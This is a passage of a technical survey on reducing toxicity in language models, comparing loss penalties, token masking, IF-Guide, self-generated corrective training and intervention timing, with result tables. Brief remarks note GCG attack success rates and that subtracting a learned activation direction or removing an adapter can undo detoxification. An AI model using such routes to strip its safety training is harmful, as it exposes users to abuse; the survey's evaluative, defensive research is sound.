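| Subtracted log-likelihood | (6 − 4)/(96 − 4) = 2.2% |

If the selector had flagged all ten copies, skipping them would have been enough, because the other 90 texts train the model to write something else. A penalty is useful because it can also offset copies the selector missed, and in this example only the subtracted log-likelihood offsets many of them.

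The penalty can also leave the loss without a minimum if its weight is too large. If a weight $\lambda$ multiplies the penalty, the last row becomes $(6-4\lambda)/(96-4\lambda)$, which reaches zero when $\lambda$ is 1.5. Above that value, the model can keep lowering the loss by making the insult less and less probable.

### Unlikelihood and reward weighting

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the unlikelihood loss to stop models from repeating themselves. It penalised words that had already appeared in the passage and kept the ordinary loss on the word that came next. When the penalty is applied to a toxic word in the training text, the penalised word is itself the next word, so the model learns not to write it but doesn't learn what to write instead.

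Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, applying unlikelihood to every token of each sentence that failed their toxicity threshold. The threshold was again extremely strict, at 0.00078, so they probably penalised many ordinary words. This may be why their unlikelihood model resisted adversarial prompts best but did badly on LAMBADA.

They also tried two milder objectives from reinforcement learning. *Reward-weighted regression* multiplies the ordinary loss of sentence $x^i$ by $e^{R(x^i)/\beta}$, where the reward $R$ is minus the toxicity score and $\beta$ controls how much the reward matters. With $\beta = 1$, the value they used, a harmless sentence has a weight of about 1 and a sentence with a toxicity of 0.9 has a weight of 0.41. The model still learns the toxic sentence, but more slowly, and no term in the loss lowers that sentence's probability.

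*Advantage-weighted regression* replaces $R$ with the reward minus a predicted reward. The prediction comes from a value head, a linear layer on top of the language model that estimates the sentence's reward at every token. The value head's squared error is part of the loss. Predicting the reward is an auxiliary task in the strict sense, because the model must predict toxicity as well as text from the same internal representations.

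However, subtracting the value head's prediction can leave the penalty too weak. If the value head predicts a toxicity of 0.7 and the sentence scores 0.9, the weight is $e^{-0.2}$, or 0.82. Toxic sentences in abusive passages, where the value head predicts high toxicity, therefore keep most of their weight.

### Keeping toxic tokens as context

When a token is masked, the model isn't trained to predict it but still reads it when predicting what follows. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tested whether masking can teach a model to recognise toxicity without teaching it to write it. They took OLMo 1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, shortly before the end of its pre-training and finished the run on about 4 billion tokens. Roughly 5% of these came from Reddit documents that had failed the original corpus's toxicity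 filter.

One version masked the loss on every Reddit sentence that a classifier scored as possibly or definitely toxic. Another applied unlikelihood only to the definitely toxic sentences, because penalising the possibly toxic ones had made the model slightly worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unlikelihood's greater sensitivity to false positives, which agrees with the derivation above.

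Both versions generated far less toxic text than a model trained on the same documents in the ordinary way. Probes trained on the models' internal activations were also better at detecting toxic comments. A model given only the harmless Reddit sentences recognised toxicity no better than the original, so this gain did not come from Reddit text alone.

The choice between the two treatments affected harmless writing:

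| Training on the Reddit documents | Perplexity on non-toxic Reddit text | Perplexity on the original corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 17.41 | 10.83 |
| Masked loss | 17.14 | 10.82 |
| Unlikelihood | 17.91 | 10.83 |

Unlikelihood training made the model less likely to reproduce both Reddit's abuse and its style. Perplexity on the general corpus did not reveal the change in style, so a developer should also measure perplexity on harmless text from the sources that supplied the toxic tokens.

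The original model, which had seen none of these documents, still wrote the least toxic text, so the claim in the paper's abstract that the method does not increase toxic output is slightly too strong. The experiment also covers only the last stretch of pre-training.

In a second test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on facts about invented authors and masked only the authors' names. The model then wrote an author's name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, and gave fully correct answers to 20.8% of the questions, compared with 28.2%. No penalty was necessary, presumably because the developers knew every token they wanted to mask, but selecting toxic tokens is much less certain.

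Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, replaced about 10% of the tokens in a corpus with plausible but wrong words, then masked the loss at exactly those positions. Masking repaired none of the damage to GPT-2 and SmolLM2 models, because the wrong words stayed in the input and still misled the models about what came next. When they instead marked the same positions in the input, the models recovered about 40% of the lost performance. Real toxic text differs because the words after an insult do follow from it, but a model trained with a mask still learns how people carry on after an insult, including any hostility that the selector did not flag.

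*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* offers evidence from a far larger model, with 120 billion parameters. The 2026 paper inserts a special marker into the corpus and masks the loss on it, so that the model learns to react to the marker but not to produce it. After fine-tuning on risky advice, the model trained with masking was markedly safer than one trained without it. The paper does not establish why, and it masks a marker instead of toxic words, so it supports loss masking in general more than its use on toxic words.

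### Masking tokens or hiding them

A developer can go further and hide the flagged token from the model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compares the two options on medical knowledge, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One version masks the loss on medical tokens, and the other also replaces them with a blank symbol.

At the largest size, the model with blanks needed about four times as much fine-tuning text as the masked model to relearn medicine, so the masked model had evidently learned something from reading the medical text. This is a problem when the developer wants to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. For toxicity, it is the reason to keep the text, since the developer wants a model that understands abuse.

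For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens instead of documents also did less harm to the model's ability in biology, a neighbouring subject. But token filtering depends on accurate labels, and even a small increase in the labelling error rate made it much less effective.

A classifier with 224 million parameters labelled each token using the text on both sides of it. Context on both sides should matter even more for toxicity, because the words after a slur may show that the writer is quoting or condemning it. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at classifying tokens, which is encouraging because most toxicity datasets label whole comments.

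Two other studies apply related ideas in fine-tuning. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trains one reference model on harmful answers and another on useful ones, scores each token by comparing the two models, and masks the tokens that look harmful. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) penalises internal activations instead of tokens, using a fixed probe's estimate of their toxicity as part of the loss. It aims to let a model learn the information in unfiltered social media posts without picking up their tone.

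### How IF-Guide selects tokens

IF-Guide, the method of Coalson and colleagues, combines token selection with the harshest of the four treatments. It selects tokens by estimating how much more toxic the model's output becomes after training on them, not by whether the tokens themselves look toxic.

The estimate uses *influence functions*, which predict how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a training example $x$ and a query $q$, made up of a prompt $u$ and a completion $c$, the influence is

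$$\mathcal{I}(x,q) = -\nabla_\theta \log \Pr(c\mid u;\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x;\theta)$$

The first gradient is the direction the parameters would have to move to make the completion more probable. The last gradient, with the minus sign, is the direction training on $x$ moves them. The influence is large when the two directions agree. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and its inverse allows larger moves where the loss is flat. $H$ has a row and a column for every parameter, so Coalson and colleagues approximate it.

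High scores on toxic queries alone often belong to words like "the", which help the model to write any text at all. Coalson and colleagues therefore subtract the influence on non-toxic queries. If $\bar g_{\text{tox}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ are the average query gradients, the score of token $j$ in document $i$ is

$$S_{ij} = -(\bar g_{\text{tox}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_{ij};\theta)$$

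The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, which its own definition of influence requires.

A two-parameter model shows the effect of the subtraction. Let $\bar g_{\text{tox}}$ be (3, 2) and $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ be (1, 2), and ignore the curvature. Training on "the" moves the parameters by (0, 1), so its influence is 2 on both the toxic and the non-toxic queries, and its score is 0. Training on "idiots" moves them by (1, 0), so its influence is 3 on the toxic queries and 1 on the non-toxic ones, and its score is 2.

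The queries came from about 20,000 toxic and 64,000 non-toxic examples in RealToxicityPrompts, separate from the test prompts. After scoring every token in the corpus, Coalson and colleagues selected the ones to penalise:

1. Set a threshold at the 99th percentile of all token scores.
2. Rank the documents, putting first those that have many tokens above the threshold and a high total score for them.
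3. Go down the ranking and flag each token above the threshold, along with one neighbour on either side.
4. Stop when the flagged tokens make up 2% of the corpus, or 20 million out of a billion.

The model then trains on the whole corpus with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tox}} = -\sum_{j\notin T}\log \Pr(x_j\mid x_{<j};\theta) + \lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log \Pr(x_j\mid x_{<j};\theta)$$

where $T$ is the set of flagged tokens and $\lambda$ is 1. The second sum is the auxiliary penalty, and it adds almost nothing to the cost of training.

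Scoring is the most compute-intensive step. Scoring a billion tokens with Llama-3.2-1B would take 145 hours on one H100 graphics processor. Lower numerical precision and a small *proxy model*, Pythia-160M, cut this to 7.5 hours. The tokens that a small model selects also work for larger models, and the choice of proxy changed TP by at most 0.045. Coalson and colleagues still say that the method is not yet practical for commercial models trained on trillions of tokens.

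### Results against preference training and steering

The table shows models trained from scratch with four passes over one billion tokens. DPO is the preference training described earlier, and RAD is reward-augmented decoding.

| Model and method | TP, all prompts | TP, toxic | TP, non-toxic | Perplexity on harmless text | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.591 | 0.848 | 0.335 | 18.7 | 50.9% |
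| + DPO | 0.433 | 0.692 | 0.174 | 19.1 | 54.4% |
| + RAD | 0.138 | 0.254 | 0.022 | – | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 0.065 | 0.101 | 0.029 | 22.2 | 46.4% |
| IF-Guide + RAD | 0.020 | 0.037 | 0.003 | – | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.593 | 0.832 | 0.353 | 17.8 | 50.7% |
| + DPO | 0.478 | 0.716 | 0.240 | 18.0 | 52.7% |
| + RAD | 0.138 | 0.246 | 0.030 | – | 51.8% |
| IF-Guide | 0.085 | 0.131 | 0.040 | 23.0 | 44.5% |

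IF-Guide's lead over RAD comes entirely from the toxic prompts. On non-toxic prompts, RAD did slightly better, without the loss of accuracy, though it needs a second model at every step of generation. On BOLD, a set of mostly harmless openings about people and groups, DPO and IF-Guide had similar TPs for Pythia-1B, 0.050 and 0.054.

The penalty reduced fluency substantially, and more so in larger models. Perplexity rose by 4% at 160 million parameters, 5% at 410 million, 19% for Pythia-1B and 29% for Llama-3.2-1B. Coalson and colleagues suspect that a billion tokens is too little data for the larger models and expect the method to scale better in practice. They may be right, but their experiments don't test this. Fluency fell much less when they applied the penalty to finished models.

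### What a second classifier found

Detoxify chose the toxic queries and also scored the output, so Coalson and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a classifier trained on ToxiGen to detect implicit toxicity. IF-Guide still had the lowest TP, but the improvement was much smaller. For Pythia-1B, these are the factors by which each method reduced TP:

| Method | Scored by Detoxify | Scored by the implicit-toxicity classifier |
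|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| RAD | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| IF-Guide | 9.1 | 2.4 |

According to the second classifier, TP fell from 0.563 to 0.230, so nearly a quarter of prompts still produced at least one continuation that it judged toxic. Some of the gap between the two classifiers' results probably reflects the use of Detoxify in both training and evaluation. Some may be real, if the method removes insults more thoroughly than polite prejudice. A classifier with more false positives would also understate large reductions more than small ones. Human ratings could distinguish between these explanations, but until they are available, the twofold reduction is the safer figure for planning.

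### Inside the trained models

Coalson and colleagues also used the *logit lens* to examine where in the model toxic predictions arise. This method applies a model's output layer to its intermediate activations to estimate token probabilities at each layer. For 426 prompts where the ordinary Pythia-1B predicted a toxic next word, that word's probability began to rise around layer 10. The DPO model followed the same pattern until the last three layers, and its final probability was 0.13, only slightly below the ordinary model's 0.16. In the IF-Guide model, the probability did not exceed 0.004 in any layer.

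This suggests that DPO hides a prediction that IF-Guide prevents. But the ordinary model had already gone wrong on these prompts, and DPO started from that same model, while IF-Guide trained a new one. Training a second ordinary model from a different random start would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of prompts.

Another test suggests that IF-Guide leaves some trace of toxicity in the model. The researchers computed the average difference between activations on toxic and non-toxic prompts, then added or subtracted multiples of it at the final layer. Adding it had no effect on the IF-Guide model, but subtracting it raised TP to 1.0. They conclude that the model has learned a direction that suppresses toxicity. Anyone with the weights could apparently reverse this suppression, unless the high scores only reflect incoherent text.

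Penalising toxic tokens during training gave some protection against adversarial prompts. The GCG attack, which searches for prompt suffixes that make a model produce specific toxic sentences, succeeded 22% of the time against the IF-Guide version of Pythia-410M and about 40% of the time against the ordinary and DPO versions.

### Choosing the penalty strength

The best evidence on penalty strength comes from the same 410-million-parameter model. With $\lambda = 0$, which is plain loss masking, TP was 0.26 and perplexity 20.8. With $\lambda = 1$, TP fell to 0.09 and perplexity rose to 21.9. Above 1, training became unstable, as one would expect of a loss without a minimum. TP rose past 0.80, and the models tended to repeat tokens endlessly.

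The results were just as sensitive to the other settings. Flagging 2.5% of tokens instead of 2% raised perplexity from 21.9 to 26.3. Flagging one neighbour on each side gave a TP of 0.09, compared with 0.43 for none and 0.45 for two. The published values may not carry over to a different corpus or selector.

A sensible search starts at $\lambda = 0$. If masking alone lowers toxicity enough, there is no reason to risk a penalty. Otherwise, the developer can raise $\lambda$ in steps of about 0.25 on a small model, score the output with a different classifier from the one that selected the tokens, and stop when the next step would harm fluency more than the drop in toxicity justifies. If the share of flagged tokens changes, $\lambda$ needs a new search, because the total strength of the penalty depends on both. Unlikelihood is safer when the selected tokens are mostly improbable. A developer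 who prefers the subtracted log-likelihood could switch it off for any token whose probability has already fallen below, say, 0.001.

Several signs show that the penalty is too strong:

- Perplexity rises on harmless text, first in the sources that supplied most of the flagged tokens.
- Dist-n falls, or the model starts to loop.
- Toxicity scores go up again as $\lambda$ increases.
- The model avoids flagged words in innocent uses, such as "kill the lights".
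- The total training loss keeps improving while the loss on unflagged tokens gets worse. The penalty term can fall without limit, so developers need to plot the two parts separately.

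## Correcting an already trained model with generated text

A developer who can't repeat pre-training can still train the finished model further. The main decision is which text to use. The text can come from web pages, or a language model can write it, including the model that needs correcting.

### Further training on non-toxic web text

*Domain-adaptive pre-training* continues ordinary next-token training on text from one domain, in this case non-toxic web pages. Gehman and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) in the 2020 experiment where toxicity labels had little effect. The method cut TP by about half on non-toxic prompts and from 0.88 to 0.59 on toxic ones. Of the other methods they tested, only the much slower PPLM did better.

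After this training, more than half of the toxic prompts still led to toxic text, perhaps because clean web pages seldom show how to continue civilly after an insult. For 327 prompts, every model tested, including the detoxified ones, produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score above 0.9. The method also needs a lot of text, since the 150,000 training documents were the cleanest 2% of a larger collection.

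### Training a model on its own cleanest text

*Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2022) replaced the web pages with text generated by the model itself. The model generated 100,000 documents, Perspective API scored them, and the researchers trained the model on the less toxic half. In the most effective version, the model first wrote documents without prompts. The researchers then took the least toxic quarter of those documents and used the first half of each as a prompt to generate the training text.

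These are the results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, tested on RealToxicityPrompts:

| Training text | Documents | TP, all prompts | TP, toxic prompts | Held-out perplexity | Average accuracy, nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59% | 90% | 10.18 | 54.3% |
| Comments that people labelled harmless | 144,000 | 61% | 90% | 11.51 | 54.6% |
| Filtered web text | 150,000 | 43% | 79% | 10.40 | 54.7% |
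| Own text, one handwritten prompt | 50,000 | 43% | 85% | 11.14 | 54.7% |
| Own text, no prompt | 50,000 | 38% | 75% | 11.22 | 54.6% |
| Own text, prompts from its cleanest documents | 50,000 | 37% | 77% | 11.19 | 54.4% |

The model's own text lowered toxicity more than web text did, with a third as many documents, but it also raised perplexity more. Most of the increase was unwanted, since perplexity rose by 0.91 even on the cleanest tenth of the held-out documents, compared with 1.01 on the whole set. DExperts, the steering method, lowered TP much further, to 18%, but it nearly doubled perplexity and cut average accuracy to 46.2%.

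Variety in the training text mattered as much as cleanliness. Text generated from a single very clean prompt had an average toxicity score of 0.0004, but training on it reduced TP only to 52%. Training on text generated from a prompt stating that the text "does not contain rude, disrespectful, and unreasonable languages" raised TP to 62%.

Perspective API both filtered the training text and scored the output, so the human ratings are important. Five people rated the most toxic continuation of each of 300 prompts. For the model with 1.3 billion parameters, the average human rating fell from 0.44 to 0.38 after training on web text and to 0.36 after training on the model's own text. The Perspective API score fell from 0.57 to 0.47 and 0.43, respectively. People therefore saw a real but smaller benefit, and only a slight advantage of self-generated text over web text.

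### Larger models and small adapters

The same experiment covered five model sizes, all pre-trained on the same corpus:

| Parameters | TP, untreated | TP, web text | TP, own text | Perplexity, untreated | Perplexity, web text | Perplexity, own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57% | 37% | 30% | 17.76 | 17.97 | 19.55 |
| 357 million | 58% | 43% | 36% | 13.18 | 13.33 | 14.39 |
| 1.3 billion | 59% | 43% | 37% | 10.18 | 10.40 | 11.19 |
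| 8.3 billion | 59% | 45% | 38% | 7.86 | 8.12 | 8.91 |
| 530 billion | 59% | 49% | 43% | 6.27 | 7.32 | 7.86 |

The untreated models were about equally toxic, which suggests that toxicity came from the corpus and not from model size. However, larger models were harder to correct. Training each model on text it had generated lowered TP by 27 points in the smallest model but only 16 in the largest, and raised perplexity by 10% in the smallest and 25% in the largest.

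Wang and colleagues tried three ways to improve the result for the largest model. One was to leave the original parameters unchanged and train only *adapters*, small layers added to the network.

| Training of the 530-billion-parameter model on its own text | TP | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 6.27 | 64.6% |
| 50,000 documents, three passes | 43% | 7.86 | 62.6% |
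| 50,000 documents, five passes | 39% | 9.63 | 58.8% |
| 100,000 documents, three passes | 41% | 7.92 | 62.0% |
| Adapters only | 41% | 7.22 | 63.3% |

Adapters gave the best compromise. Training on more text also helped, with little downside, but more passes over the same text caused overfitting. At 1.3 and 8.3 billion parameters, adapters made almost no difference, so the reason to use them at those sizes is to save memory. Anyone who has the weights can remove an adapter and recover the original model.

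### Why a model's own text may disturb it less

Ordinary training changes a model's parameters most on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. A model's own text consists mostly of high-probability tokens, so training on it changes the parameters less. The 1.3-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 5.98 on its own text and 7.93 on the web text.

*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation on programming and mathematics. Training Llama 3 8B Instruct on human-written programs lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 35%, while training it on its own correct programs raised them by 3%. The researchers then repeated the training on human-written programs but masked the loss on every token with a perplexity above 2.5, meaning a probability below 40%. Scores on the other tasks stayed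 within 0.2% of the original. The harm therefore seems to come from tokens to which the model assigns a low probability, whether a person or a model wrote them.

Masking could make outside text safer for detoxification too, but none of these studies tested this. It might also remove the tokens most useful for correcting the model. If a model predicts "idiots" where the training text has "people", then "people" is the surprising token and may be masked.

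There is a further reason why filtering matters so much. If a model samples text exactly according to its own probabilities, the average training gradient on that text is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big] = \sum_x \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_x p_\theta(x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

At the start of training, a large unfiltered sample would therefore not push the model in any particular direction. The correction comes from removing the toxic half. Wang and colleagues also used nucleus sampling, which drops the least likely tokens at each step, so their training text was more predictable than text sampled from the model's full distribution. This may explain why perplexity on human text rose more after training on the model's own text than on web pages, even though the generated text had lower perplexity under the model.

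Training a model on its own text can also fail to teach it new skills. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested a method in which a model writes answers and learns from a copy of itself that has seen the correct ones. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average accuracy on general benchmarks stayed at 66.0%, but accuracy on the new task of using software tools fell from 52.6% to 35.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised tool-use accuracy to 66.0% but lowered the general average to 64.0%. Their own method trains the model on the correct answers, but has it match the copy's probabilities for every possible next token. It reached 67.0% on tool use and 64.8% on the general benchmarks. They did not study toxicity, where the model usually knows how to write politely and only needs to do so more often.

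### UniDetox and the toxic copy

UniDetox, the method of Lu and colleagues, aims to produce one small set of corrective text that works on many models. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on 25,150 hateful statements.
2. Sample 640 texts of up to 256 tokens by contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that the original model finds more probable than the toxic copy does.
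3. Fine-tune the target model on those texts.

The texts aren't replies to hate speech. They begin without a prompt, and many resemble news articles. A short derivation explains why they might still help. Let $\theta$ be the original parameters, and let $\tau$ be the change that turned them into the toxic copy's parameters, $\theta+\tau$. A text $x$ receives the score

$$s(x) = \log p_{\theta}(x) - \log p_{\theta+\tau}(x)$$

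If the change is small, a first-order approximation gives the toxic copy's log-probability as

$$\log p_{\theta+\tau}(x) \approx \log p_{\theta}(x) + \tau^{\top} g(x), \qquad g(x) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$$

Substituting this into the score leaves $s(x) \approx -\tau^{\top} g(x)$. One fine-tuning step on $x$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $\eta\, g(x)$, so the score is high when that step points away from the toxic copy. The last line of the derivation in the paper's appendix has the wrong sign, but the main text is correct.

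Suppose a model can output only two tokens, "idiots" and "people", and its parameters are their logits. Both logits start at 0, and training on toxic text changes them by $\tau = (0.2, -0.2)$.

| Token | Original probability | Toxic copy's probability | Exact score | Approximation $-\tau^{\top}g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiots | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 | −0.20 |
| people | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

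Contrastive decoding favours "people", for which $g$ is $(-0.5, 0.5)$. A fine-tuning step with a learning rate of 0.4 changes the logits by $(-0.2, 0.2)$, which is $-\tau$, and raises the probability of "people" to 0.60.

The derivation covers one small step in the model that produced the text. It does not explain why the same text should work after thousands of steps in a different model, whose parameters have no direct counterpart in GPT-2. Results from *task arithmetic*, which subtracts $\tau$ from the parameters directly, add to the doubt, because the method left LLaMA2-7B's TP unchanged at 0.58 when its strength was limited to protect fluency.

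### Results on four models

Lu and colleagues tuned UniDetox on GPT-2 XL and applied the same settings to the other models. The table gives results on ToxiGen prompts about the groups covered by the hateful statements. TP comes from Perspective API, which they did not use for tuning. "Plain samples" are 640 texts that GPT-2 XL generated without contrast with the toxic copy. "Low" and "high" are learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00005.

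| Model | TP, untreated | TP, plain samples | TP, low | TP, high | Dist-3, untreated / low / high | MMLU, untreated / low / high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.46 / 0.41 / 0.41 | 32.1% / 30.6% / 31.4% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.44 / 0.42 / 0.30 | 34.4% / 34.1% / 30.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.46 / 0.36 / 0.25 | 39.3% / 33.6% / 34.0% |
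| LLaMA2-7B | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.45 / 0.42 / 0.27 | 41.7% / 37.3% / 36.3% |

The high learning rate greatly reduced toxicity in all three larger models, but their text became much less varied. The low rate preserved more variety but reduced toxicity only slightly in LLaMA2-7B, which still lost more than four points on MMLU. The paper states that UniDetox detoxified every model best. On Falcon-7B, however, DExperts had a lower TP (0.11) and reduced variety and MMLU scores less, though its output had a much higher perplexity.

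Surprisingly, the plain samples also reduced toxicity in three of the four models, by 45% to 65% as much as UniDetox did at the low learning rate, although the models trained on them for fewer steps. One likely reason is that unprompted GPT-2 text is already mild, with an average Detoxify score of 0.008, compared with 0.003 for the UniDetox text. Training on any ordinary prose may draw a model away from the style of ToxiGen's prompts. No model trained on plain samples at the high learning rate, so the experiment can't show how much of the largest reductions depended on the toxic copy.

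The paper also reports less politically biased content. A classifier labelled 50.8% of the plain samples as left-leaning, 23.3% as right-leaning and 25.9% as centrist. For the UniDetox text, the figures were 44.6%, 30.2% and 25.3%. The UniDetox text was therefore more evenly split between left and right, but no less partisan overall. These figures describe the training text, not the corrected models' output.

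UniDetox takes little compute. Making the toxic copy took about 2.5 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and the fine-tuning took about two more. But the text it generates suits older base models better than chat models. At the low learning rate, LLaMA2-7B-chat became more toxic, with TP rising from 0.39 to 0.44 according to Detoxify, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 43.4% to 34.6%. Imitating GPT-2 may do little to improve a model that has already learned to answer politely.

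### Training on corrected outputs

Instruction-tuned models can instead learn from corrections of their own mistakes. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *CMD*, observed that a model often writes toxic text because it is following a toxic prompt. To build training examples, they used a small detector to find the toxic parts of a prompt, another model to replace them, and the target model to continue the cleaned version. Perspective API picks the least toxic of several continuations, and an added loss draws the target model towards it and away from toxic ones. The trained model performs all these steps itself, cleaning the prompt before continuing it.

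On RealToxicityPrompts, this training lowered TP from 31% to 5.5% for GPT-2 XL, from 30% to 4.3% for LLaMA2-7B and from 26% to 4.3% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The reduction was larger on toxic prompts, from 79% to 6% for LLaMA2-7B. The paper reports that 90% of the test prompts were toxic, but its averages are only possible if 90% were non-toxic. The training and test prompts came from the same collection, and Perspective API was used both to select the examples and to score the results. Cleaning each prompt takes extra computation, and the model no longer continues exactly what the user wrote.

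Newer models can do more of the detection themselves. Before training, Mistral-7B-Instruct found only 13% of the toxic segments in Tang and colleagues' test. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could classify whole ToxiGen statements almost perfectly. The base version wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless statements, so the paper's method, Self-Reflective Detoxification, needs an instruction-tuned model.

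The model first lists words that often occur in its own toxic output. When one of these words appears in newly generated text, the model checks whether the sentence is toxic and, if so, rewrites it. The original and the rewrite form a pair for DPO, the preference training described earlier. Zhang and colleagues compared these pairs with two existing sets, ParaDetox (written by people) and DetoxLLM (generated by ChatGPT). The table shows the share of all outputs that Perspective API scored as toxic, a measure that is not comparable with TP.

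| Model | Untreated | ParaDetox | DetoxLLM | Own corrections | Perplexity, untreated → own corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 20.0% | 1.85 → 4.44 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.3% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 21.5% | 2.77 → 3.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.7% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% | 5.38 → 4.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.1% | 33.6% | 30.7% | 13.7% | 2.11 → 4.82 |

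The models' own corrections worked best in every case. In a separate test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with 6,000 prompts for each method, training on CMD's data lowered the share of toxic outputs from 26.8% to 14.4%, and the new method lowered it to 11.4%. Perspective API scored the results but was not used to choose the training pairs, so this test is fairer evidence than CMD's own results.

The reported effect on knowledge is harder to trust. MMLU accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct going from 60.5% to 63.2%. But Zhang and colleagues measured only 47.5% for the untreated Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while Zhu and colleagues measured 68.3% for the same model. The lower score is probably due to how Zhang and colleagues presented the questions or extracted the answers, so small gains may reflect answer format more than knowledge.

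### Signs that the correction has failed

Falling perplexity can mean that the output has become repetitive, as it did in the three larger models after UniDetox training at the high rate. This is unsurprising, since 3,000 steps with eight texts each amount to more than 37 passes over the 640 texts. Wang and colleagues found that three passes were a good stopping point for their much larger collections.

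The low starting perplexities in Zhang and colleagues' table are ambiguous for the same reason. A value of 1.85 means that the scoring model assigned high probability to most tokens, as it would in repetitive or formulaic text. The later rise to 4.44 could therefore be an improvement. Measuring Dist-n and reading some of the output would show whether it is.

Another sign of failure is an improvement that appears only on material similar to the training text. Lu and colleagues tested for this by omitting disability from the hateful statements used to make the toxic copy. With the high learning rate, TP on prompts about disability still fell, from 0.67 to 0.06 for OPT-6.7B and from 0.27 to 0.09 for LLaMA2-7B. This is encouraging, but these prompts had the same source and style as the others. Zhang and colleagues also used ToxiGen for both training and testing. A stronger test would hold out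 a whole group, a whole dataset and a different format, such as conversation, and include dialects missing from the training text.

A model can also produce toxic text less often while its worst outputs remain almost as toxic. Self-Reflective Detoxification halved the share of toxic outputs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the highest toxicity score in the test fell only from 0.97 to 0.91. If a single abusive reply would be a serious problem, the developer still needs to check outputs while the model is in use.

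## Choosing when in training to intervene

A developer can label text or penalise toxic tokens from the first step of pre-training, begin part-way through, or wait until the base model is finished. The argument for starting early is that a model that never learns to write abuse has no habit to suppress, and later training has less to bring back. Starting late means the model can first learn grammar and facts from ordinary text undisturbed, and it takes much less compute. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues needed about 5,000 processor-hours for each pre-training run and about 16 for fine-tuning, so one early attempt took as much compute as about 300 late ones.

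### Starting at 0%, 20% or 60% of pre-training

Sam and colleagues pre-trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. They used the rewritten pages, refusals, moral-education articles and harmfulness tags from Maini and colleagues' work, and varied only the point in training at which these were introduced. Before that point, they trained the models only on text rated as safe. In the fourth schedule, they used only safe text throughout.

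The best starting point depended on the test and on whether the model generated text by ordinary sampling or by the tag-guided Safe Beam Search.

| Test | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, harmful completions | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction and safety training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning on school mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
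| Under GCG attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe, which agrees with Maini and colleagues' finding that strict filtering backfires. The result after benign fine-tuning is less certain than the table suggests. The paper gives the best starting point as between 20% and 60% in its abstract, roughly 20% in its results section, and 0% or 20% in the caption of the relevant chart, so only 20% fits all three.

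Early intervention did not disturb general learning:

| Start | Average of seven benchmarks | TriviaQA | Average without TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2% | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 41.2% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 40.5% |
| Never (safe text only) | 36.1% | 6.0% | 41.1% |

Most of the gap between the earliest start and safe-only training comes from one test of factual recall (last column, calculated from the published scores). Rewritten pages may help by supplying facts that safe-only text lacks, although Maini and colleagues found almost no loss on TriviaQA from safe-only training, and all their scores were far higher than those of Sam and colleagues. Sam and colleagues gave the models no example questions, so their scores may partly reflect how well a model recognises that it should give a short answer. The dialogues in the synthetic text could teach that too.

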